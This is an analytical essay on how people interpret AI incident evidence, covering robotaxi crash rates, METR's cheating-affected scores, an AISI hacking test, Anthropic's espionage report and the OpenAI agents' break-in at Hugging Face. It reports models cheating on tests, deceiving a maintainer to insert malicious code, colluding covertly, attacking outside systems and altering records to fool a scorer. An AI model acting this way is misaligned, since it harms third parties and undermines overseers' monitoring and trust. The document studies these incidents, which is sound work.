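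The number of AI incidents can rise while their rate falls. Driverless cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, were involved in 16 crashes serious enough for a police report in 2023 and 47 in 2024. The number per million miles fell from 1.75 to 1.18 because the cars drove much further. These figures come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety preprint that has been submitted to a journal.

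### Driverless cars and the missing miles

The US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counts 3,773 filings for crashes up to August 2026. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and some filings describe a scrape in a car park or a car that a person was driving at the time. Excluding duplicates and filings of these two kinds leaves 2,450 incidents. That number can't be compared with police statistics on human drivers, because until June 2025 the regulator required companies to report almost any contact, however slight.

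To make a fair comparison with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the crashes where this didn't happen. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, whose driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles. Excluding motorways, human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

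Waymo's cars look better or worse than human drivers depending on which crashes are counted. The middle row below is the published result, and the other rows come from the same data.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those coded "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
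| Only those coded "yes" | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it counts every bump by a Waymo but only those human crashes that were reported to the police. The other two rows depend on the judgment of three people reading accounts that the companies wrote and partly blacked out. When Jang asked an AI model a similar question, it classed 27 per cent of a comparable set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 61 per cent below the human one. Waymo would be no better than human drivers only if Teoh and colleagues had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 crashes they coded "no". They probably made some errors, but are unlikely to have made that many.

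Jang also found that the companies' wording affects how a reader interprets a crash. In 26 cases, the record of where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had hit the other one. The AI model, reading only the company's description, agreed in 7 of them, although its instructions were to go by physical contact and ignore fault. In about 18 per cent of cases in other tests, adding or changing irrelevant details, such as the operator's name, changed the model's verdict on whether a crash was reportable. People reading the same descriptions may do better or worse than the model.

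The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Kusano, Scanlon and their colleagues all work at Waymo. The company now publishes updated figures using the same methods. Over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, it reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

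Waymo's baseline for human drivers is open to argument. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo corrects for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report, but the same correction would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. The rest of the gap presumably comes from other choices, such as where each study drew the city's boundaries and the extra weight Waymo gives to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

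Waymo's study uses a human baseline five times as high as the independent one, but it also counts more injuries against Waymo, because it includes minor alleged injuries that Teoh and colleagues often judged too slight for a police report. A sceptic who stopped at the baseline would miss this second difference. The reduction in San Francisco is 90 per cent on Waymo's figures and 76 per cent on the institute's. Across all the cities, it is 82 and 81 per cent. The very close overall agreement is partly luck, since the studies differ in period and method, but the independent study is hard to read as a refutation of the company's.

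Other critics object to comparing the cars with average drivers. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Streetsblog's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the complaint in its headline. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a stricter standard from Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, who would compare the cars with a "careful and competent" driver who slows down when a street looks chaotic. No one records how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Comparing Waymo with people in the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, is a partial substitute. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an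 analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

About half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure someone. Teoh and colleagues also found no fatal crashes, but this is very weak evidence because one would expect only about one in 50 million miles at the human rate.

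Crash rates can't be calculated for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish their mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out. Jang instead compared the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, which requires no mileage, but the results depend on how a serious crash is defined. If a crash counts as serious whenever either vehicle is towed, reversing accidents look about ten times as common among serious driverless crashes as among serious human-driven ones. But companies tow their own cars after minor knocks to the sensors. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing accidents were left.

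### A score that depends on how cheating counts

Tests of AI models seem less exposed to this problem, since the tester controls the conditions and knows how many attempts the model made. METR, whose tests supplied a crux for the forecasters, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of doing the task.

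| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The upper limit of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

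Each rule has a reasonable argument behind it. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work, so counting cheating as failure seems right. But the model may have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Someone concerned with what a model could achieve by any means might prefer to count cheating as success. A reader who saw the three results first could choose the rule that gave the result they wanted and still defend it plausibly.

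METR had some protection against this because its standard rule was already to count cheating as failure. Because METR followed that rule, nobody chose the 11.3-hour figure for its size. That doesn't make the figure accurate, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

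METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly and that OpenAI had caught and shared incidents of it, since this suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to hide it. Bayes' rule requires anyone reassured by open misbehaviour to worry more in its absence, though a critic may feel that METR has arranged to be worried whatever happens. But a model that had really improved would also misbehave less, and METR says that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell the difference.

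### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a count that did have a denominator. Its staff had given seven AI models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, for 122 runs in total. In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the internet, which was not part of the task. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a volunteer maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

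Ten of the 122 runs is 8 per cent, but the rate varied widely by model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. One agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to others, and the runs should not be treated as independent trials.

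The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its limits. Nobody had told the models not to deceive people.

A fair-minded person who doubts the danger can make a good case from this evidence. The institute asked the models to hack, gave some of them an apparently impossible task, and removed protections that ordinary users can't remove. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one model, which may have thought it was in a fictional exercise. A volunteer's ordinary caution stopped the worst of it. Five of the seven models took no such actions, and the institute has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The tests didn't measure how often an AI model would do this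 in an office.

There is also a good case for worry. A model chose deception as a means to an end, though nobody had asked for it. The faulty instructions can't fully explain this, because in some runs the model did the same thing when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. The filters might have blocked some of the actions, but they would not have changed what the model was trying to do. Companies and testers also run models in privileged conditions, so a setup that is unavailable to the public can still be in use. The institute says that in several cases only human vigilance narrowly prevented success. It also admits that it had not expected behaviour this serious, and it is now reviewing old tests for cases it may have missed.

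These two readings contradict each other less than their supporters might think. The first mostly concerns how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use, and the second concerns whether it can happen at all. The security researcher Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). An AI that does what it was told in a way nobody wanted is compatible with both readings. Motivated reasoning becomes a better explanation when someone assumes the behaviour is common because it can happen, or treats not knowing how often it happens as proof that it is rare.

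### How this compares with guns and climate

In Lord and colleagues' experiment, students' views moved furthest towards the side they already favoured after they read how each study was done and what its critics said. AI incident reports consist largely of this kind of material. The institute's report has enough caveats and enough alarming detail that a reader could quote it accurately to support either dismissal or panic.

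People can also apply unequal scrutiny to the same study. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected to how much Teoh and colleagues had to clean the data before they could compare anything. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, welcomed the study as a corrective to judging the cars by "a single viral video". Neither reaction shows bias by itself. Showing bias would require evidence that Jalopnik would accept as much data cleaning in a study that found the cars dangerous, or that the association's head would believe a video of a robotaxi avoiding a child without asking for millions of miles of data.

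The gun-ban table, like Hemesath and Tepe's tables about AI, contained all the numbers readers needed, so the researchers could score readers' answers. Real AI incident records often lack the totals, so being good with numbers doesn't help, and there is no correct answer to measure bias against. Two people who disagree about what 750 incidents show may each be making an honest guess at the missing total.

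Political loyalties are also less settled on AI incidents. An American who hears a new figure on gun deaths or global temperature usually knows which party will like it, but it is much less obvious who should be pleased by a low crash rate for robotaxis. Opinions about robotaxis also need not follow from opinions about whether AI threatens humanity. A person who fears that AI will destroy humanity can consistently take a Waymo to work. There is therefore less scope for identity-protective cognition, at least until parties adopt positions on particular kinds of incident. For now, personal motives, such as a job as a taxi driver or shares in an AI company, may matter more.

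The largest difference is in who holds the data. Gun manufacturers don't count the dead, and oil companies don't keep the world's temperature records. But Waymo decides whether to publish its mileage, robotaxi companies write the accounts of their own crashes, and OpenAI had a right of approval over METR's post. Distrust of the evidence is therefore more reasonable here than it is for climate, and harder to distinguish from a wish not to believe it. It also creates an odd incentive. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will appear more dangerous than one that does neither. (How people reacted to such disclosures is the subject of the next section.)

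Teoh and colleagues want the regulator to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, and to record whether a human was supervising. For AI agents, the equivalent would be the number of runs for each model and what the model had permission to do.

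## How disclosed AI incidents were received

Outsiders have to decide how far to believe an AI company's account of an incident involving its own models. An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 drew an unusual amount of comment. Some people disputed what had happened. Others accepted the facts but disagreed about what they showed about AI in general, or about what governments should do.

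### The espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), claims that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The company believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. It also admitted that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work.

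Security researchers first complained that they couldn't check any of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote the next day that the report had no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations search their systems for the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with firms and laboratories it had agreements with. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes both men.

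Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had to step in and how reliable Claude's output was. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, said he would want to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. He also found it hard to believe that the models followed the attackers' instructions so well when they frustrate everyone else. Daniel Card, another security specialist, dismissed the disclosure as marketing, heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported.

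Much of the argument about autonomy depends on what the 80 to 90 per cent is a percentage of. In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Measured in hours, the AI did nearly all the work. But the operator spent those minutes deciding whether to go ahead, and the hours don't include building the software that directed Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built that software and that this was the hardest part. He still thought the hackers had gained a great deal, since the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

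Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 per cent figure. She told Live Science (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*) that the AI had carried out the separate steps while humans supervised the critical decisions. Klein described it in much the same way, and the two seem to disagree more about whether to call the attack autonomous than about what happened.

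### What people concluded from the espionage report

People who agreed on the facts could still disagree about their importance. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks "trivial and not scary" but found it frightening that the AI had largely organised them. Beaumont said the hackers weren't inventing anything new. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's autonomy, but he still saw cause for concern because AI tools had made espionage easier to attempt.

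Others took the report as confirmation of what they had expected. *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, said that people had expected such attacks for a while and that this one had come sooner than some thought. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the technology company Cisco, said "We knew this was going to happen", but she was puzzled that Chinese spies would choose an American model whose owner could watch them. She suspected that they had wanted to be noticed. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, joked about the same choice, asking why China's hackers had to use Anthropic if the country was doing so well in AI.

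The angriest dispute was over policy. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, wrote that AI "is going to destroy us - sooner than we think" unless regulation became a national priority. LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to push for regulation that would eliminate open-source models, which anyone can download and run. IBTimes UK reported his reply in *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Meta released open models at the time, so LeCun had an interest in the outcome too.

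David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, had made almost the same accusation on 14 October, a month before the report appeared. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy". Anyone who already believed this could use it to explain an alarming report from Anthropic, regardless of the report's contents.

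The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* gave a more specific reason for distrust. In 2024 Anthropic's head of security had claimed that one of its models could easily find complex software vulnerabilities. An outside researcher looked at the example and concluded that the model had apparently hallucinated both the vulnerability and the fix. A past exaggeration is a fair reason to give the next claim less weight, but it doesn't show that the next claim is false.

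### What later evidence showed

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the way of working the company had described in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state spies to individual criminals. This time Anthropic included indicators of compromise. It also noted that Microsoft had published its own report in July on a method used by one of the groups.

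The new report supports those who said in 2025 that AI-directed hacking would matter, but it does little to settle how much of the original campaign Claude carried out. People were still choosing the targets and reviewing the stolen data, and Anthropic says it picked the cases for being notable rather than typical. Apart from Microsoft's report, the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose account was in doubt. MITRE, which catalogues hacking methods, now has an entry for the 2025 campaign, but it follows Anthropic's account so closely that it adds no obvious confirmation.

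The sceptics' broader claims have held up less well than their complaints about the report. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* describes independent researchers finding that AI agents could not yet do multi-step tasks without human input. By July 2026 that was plainly untrue, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents had kept up an attack for days without human direction. The finding may still have been true of Claude in September 2025.

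### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a hacking test called ExploitGym. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. Willison notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face already had (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

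The victim had reported the break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved. This counts against the view of Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, that OpenAI's disclosure was mostly public relations, though he may be right about how OpenAI chose to present the story. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, also contains admissions that a publicist would probably have left out. For instance, an alert on 27 June led staff to find agents using an internal system to exchange messages, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

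Outsiders had far more to go on than in the espionage case.

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| First public report | Anthropic | Hugging Face |
| Account from a named victim | None in Anthropic's report | Hugging Face's own technical report |
| Records of the AI's actions | Not published | About 1,300 transcripts shown to outside investigators |

Few people disputed that the break-in had happened, but observers disagreed about what the agents had been trying to do. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. OpenAI's August report similarly says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

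A different explanation came out the same day. OpenAI had let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. By then the agents could produce the correct answer to any task in the test, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it.

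In fact OpenAI used no such scorer. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they had.

The two explanations overlap, since OpenAI also describes attempts to trick the grader, and Wijk and colleagues say only that understanding the scorer was the primary motive. The difference still matters because hiding the answers better might solve the problem if the agents were trying to get answers, but if they were trying to deceive whatever was checking them, the problem would remain on tests with no answers to steal.

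OpenAI and the investigators also describe the agents' tampering differently. OpenAI says it saw attempts to alter the record of actions, but none affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and all of these alterations were small and obvious tests. The two statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the agents altered.

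The investigators' interpretation is better supported on motive because it rests on the agents' messages and written reasoning. They describe its weaknesses at length. They had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

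### An accident or a warning

OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed several rare things to go wrong at once, including impossible test questions and very persistent models. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. In early experiments, giving a model the instructions that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce the model's tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

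A less reassuring finding in the same report comes from OpenAI's review of one of the training runs behind the main model. The model probed systems it was not supposed to touch increasingly often as training went on, and the training sometimes rewarded it for doing so. The particular combination of events in July may have been rare, but the behavior behind it had become more common before the test began.

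Security specialists mostly focused on the company. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the break-in largely as a failure of monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the same failure in its headline. Safety researchers paid more attention to the agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". One reader of her post thought the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. Another asked why OpenAI had not run the test on a computer with no internet connection.

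Her percentage is hard to evaluate, because nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on a test to taking over the world. The reader's simpler explanation isn't very reassuring either, because a system that was trying hard to complete a task would still have deceived its examiners.

Casar, the Democratic congressman, wanted mandatory independent testing, while Townhall's conservative commentator saw an excuse for more government power. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, safety researchers at METR made a narrower request, for independent investigators to trace the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, attacked OpenAI's restrictive terms and said that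 legislators should consider compelling companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents. Tentler had wanted something similar from Anthropic. Both people who thought a company was exaggerating the danger and people who thought one might be hiding it asked for outsiders to see the records.

### Whether commentators used one standard

A person's reaction to a single incident is weak evidence of how they reason. Comparing how they treat alarming and reassuring evidence of similar quality is more informative. Someone who demands logs before accepting an alarming claim but accepts a reassuring one from a press release is applying a double standard, though not necessarily because of what they want to be true.

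LeCun does rather badly on this test. When he called Anthropic's study dubious, he reposted a critique that another user had produced by asking Claude to judge the study. Later, when Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm about hacking, he dismissed it as "BS from self-delusion". TelecomLive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports that he was responding to a claim by the security company Aisle that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same work. Aisle sells AI security, so, like Anthropic, it had an interest in the matter.

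In LeCun's defence, a reader can check a chatbot's criticisms of a report against the report itself, and other people can test a claim about small models more easily than a claim about a company's private logs. LeCun has also long thought that language models are less capable than their makers suppose, and someone who believes that will need less evidence to accept Aisle's claim than Anthropic's. He also made these comments in two short posts rather than in a considered assessment.

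LeCun's views on policy, at least, have been consistent. In June 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he condemned the United States for blocking foreigners' use of two of Anthropic's models and compared the block to banning the printing press. He accepted safety limits but opposed restricting the spread of knowledge.

The American government's position looks less consistent. Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, yet the United States treated Anthropic's models as too sensitive for foreigners to use. A government can want to keep a valuable technology from its rivals without contradicting itself by denying that it threatens humanity. But it is harder to see how the models could be powerful enough to justify the ban if warnings about what hackers could do with them were just fear-mongering.

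The Stack accepted some unwelcome news when the evidence was better. In the article that attacked Anthropic's report, it praised reports by OpenAI and the security company Volexity that also said hackers linked to China were using AI, because they gave technical details that Anthropic had left out. This is only a modest test, since both of those reports described less impressive uses of AI.

Murphy accepted an alarming report that no outsider had verified, and drew a very large conclusion from it. Calling this a double standard would require knowing how he treats an AI company's reassuring report that is equally hard to check. The same is true of most people who took the report as confirmation.

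Wijk and colleagues show more care with evidence on their own side. They warn that their AI assistants may have made the attacking agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, and may also have been too kind about the agents' deceptions. They also report a less alarming finding, that in the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about altering their records always aimed to fool the automated scorer and not people.

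Cotra mentions it too, but thinks the agents could easily have aimed at people instead. She also fears that future groups of agents will hide better, so there may be no other warning this clear. By Bayes' rule, a year with no visible incidents should still reassure her, but only a little if hiding is easy.

Marcus rejected Patel's account of the break-in but publicised other incidents, so he doesn't always favour one side. In the espionage case, Beaumont and Tentler named the evidence they found missing, so readers can later check whether they are consistent. Anthropic's September 2026 report contains indicators of compromise, and outside investigators have read the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Either man could accept this newer evidence and still doubt the November 2025 report without contradicting himself. If he rejected the newer evidence too and asked for something else,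 his original objection would start to look like an excuse.

These people are not a representative sample. Journalists quote those who have strong opinions and express them well, and an article about divided experts has to quote experts who disagree. A security engineer who found Anthropic's report plausible but unimportant probably posted nothing. Polls taken before and after the summer of 2026 are a better guide to how the public reacted, and they show that opinion changed much less than the headlines would suggest.

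The quotations also don't show why people said what they did. Someone who wanted AI to be harmless would say "This is marketing", but so would someone with no preference who had watched security companies exaggerate threats for twenty years. Nobody quoted here gave a probability before reading the reports, so there is no way to calculate how much the evidence should have changed their views.

### Changes of mind in public

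Cotra (2026) published the most detailed change of mind about either incident. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had got wrong before the investigation. She had assumed a few agents had escaped separately, not that hundreds had worked together. She had thought reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled, and had believed the agents were after the test answers. She had also not expected them to sacrifice their own results to help the others, or to work so hard at altering the records of what they had done.

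Her post describes her earlier beliefs in enough detail for readers to see which facts changed them, which is unusual. But all five corrections made her more worried, and she already expected very rapid advances in AI. The post is good evidence that she revised her beliefs about the incident, but weaker evidence that she would be as quick to announce five corrections that made AI look safer.

She added an explanation on 30 August in response to readers' questions. Some had thought she was predicting an AI takeover within six months. Her actual forecast was that AI agents would probably become able, in that time, to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, which she regarded as a possible first step towards a takeover. The forecast runs to around the end of February 2027, although an ability that no agent has used would be hard to observe.

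OpenAI also changed its description of the incident. In July it had called the break-in a security incident and stressed that the models meant no harm and were only trying to solve the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and the company admitted in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI had learned a good deal in five weeks, but it also knew that outside investigators were about to publish a report, so the change can't be attributed to new evidence alone.

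Well-known sceptics who said that either incident had made them more worried are harder to find. The reason may be stubbornness, or it may be that a sceptic who triples a very low estimate, as in the forecasting example, still has little to announce. Because much of the debate takes place in short posts, such a sceptic would look the same as one who had ignored the evidence.

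## Trials of ways to reduce the bias

If people misjudge evidence partly because they want a particular answer, giving them a reason to want the right one, most simply money, should help. John Bullock and his colleagues asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, and offered some of them small payments for correct answers. The payments shrank the gap between the parties' supporters by more than half. The gap shrank further when people could also earn money for admitting that they didn't know.

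Researchers disagree about why paying people for correct answers narrows the gap between the parties' answers. Unpaid respondents may give answers that favor their party without believing them, in which case payment only gets them to report their real beliefs. Surveys would then exaggerate how far apart the parties' beliefs are, and there would be less bias to reduce. But payment may also make people think harder and change their minds, or lead them to give the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct.

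Steve Rathje and his colleagues found some evidence that payment affects judgment itself. When they paid people to tell true political headlines from false ones, partisan bias fell by about 30 per cent, mostly because people accepted more true headlines that suited the other party. Paying people to pick out headlines their political allies would like made them less accurate. But people may not believe the answers they are paid to give, and payment doesn't remove the bias. Thaler's participants could win a bonus for accuracy and still trusted messages that suited their views about 9 points more.

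Paying people for correct answers also requires that somebody know the answer. A researcher could pay people for reading a table of robotaxi crashes correctly, but not for correctly predicting what will happen in 2100.

Encouraging people to be accurate may also help when the correct answer isn't known. *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, 2014) found that people followed their party less on an energy law when they were explicitly encouraged to form an accurate opinion. They also followed it less when some members of both parties supported the law, but not when the law had consensus support from both parties.

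What the encouragement asks people to do seems to matter. In 1984 Lord and Lepper returned to their death penalty studies with Elizabeth Preston. They asked some students to be fair and unbiased, and others to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. Considering the opposite corrected the bias more. This makes sense if people already think they are being fair, because an instruction to be fair then gives them nothing new to do. (Taber and Lodge's students heard it repeatedly, to little effect.)

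Anyone can try this technique on evidence of AI risk. A reader who dismisses the AI Security Institute's 10 bad runs out of 122 because the test was artificial can ask whether she would have dismissed a result of 0 out of 122 for the same reason. But Lord and his colleagues prompted their students to do this, and few people arguing online have a researcher to prompt them.

Telling people about motivated reasoning is a riskier remedy. Kahan has warned that it can provoke more motivated reasoning, because people who think the researcher sides with their opponents may hear the explanation as an attack. This warning follows from his theory, not from an experiment. The reaction is easy to imagine in disputes about AI, where someone who is told that he doubts the risk to protect his income will probably reply that safety researchers also have incomes to protect.

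### Changing the remedy that comes with the evidence

In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) changed the response that the evidence seemed to require, without trying to change people's motives. They gave 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England the same scientific information about climate change, but paired it with different policies. Some participants learned about geoengineering, which means deliberately intervening in the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the earth.

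People with opposing cultural values disagreed less about whether the climate science was valid after they learned that geoengineering might supplement limits on carbon dioxide. Individualists usually hear about warming together with demands to restrict industry. Geoengineering lets them accept the science and treat warming as a problem for engineers. People who read about geoengineering were also slightly more concerned about the climate than the comparison group, although critics had feared that talk of a technical fix would make people complacent.

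This is fairly direct evidence for identity-protective cognition. The science stayed the same while its meaning for the group changed, so plain confirmation bias shouldn't have produced a different judgment. Readers could still have had an honest reason to be more suspicious of science presented with a call for restrictions, if they thought campaigners had selected it. The method may also have reduced disagreement without making judgments more accurate, since it would presumably work just as well for a bad study.

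Nobody seems to have tested whether changing the policy attached to evidence of AI risk reduces the bias. In polls, Trump's voters and their opponents differed less over whether AI might destroy humanity than over whether to pause it, which suggests starting there. A researcher could give everyone the same account of the Hugging Face break-in, add a call for a pause to some copies and a plan for stronger American cyber defences to others, and see whether readers on the right found the account more believable with the defence plan.

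### Arguing with a chatbot

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether plain argument could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. People described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot spent three rounds answering their particular reasons for it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This was a surprise because conspiracy theories are thought to satisfy psychological needs that facts can't address. Many believers may never have met anyone who knew enough to answer them.

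The participants had little reason to see the chatbot as a political opponent, but DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave people such a reason in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that a government's budget works like a household's. Each then discussed that belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

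Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party's sources. A stronger version of this message also described the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and included a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was more likely to object to.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
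|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Biased data | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| Biased data, Altman's politics and photograph | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent with the stronger message. That is a large effect for a few sentences and a photograph, but ChatGPT kept more than two-thirds of its influence over people who had just heard that it was working for the other side.

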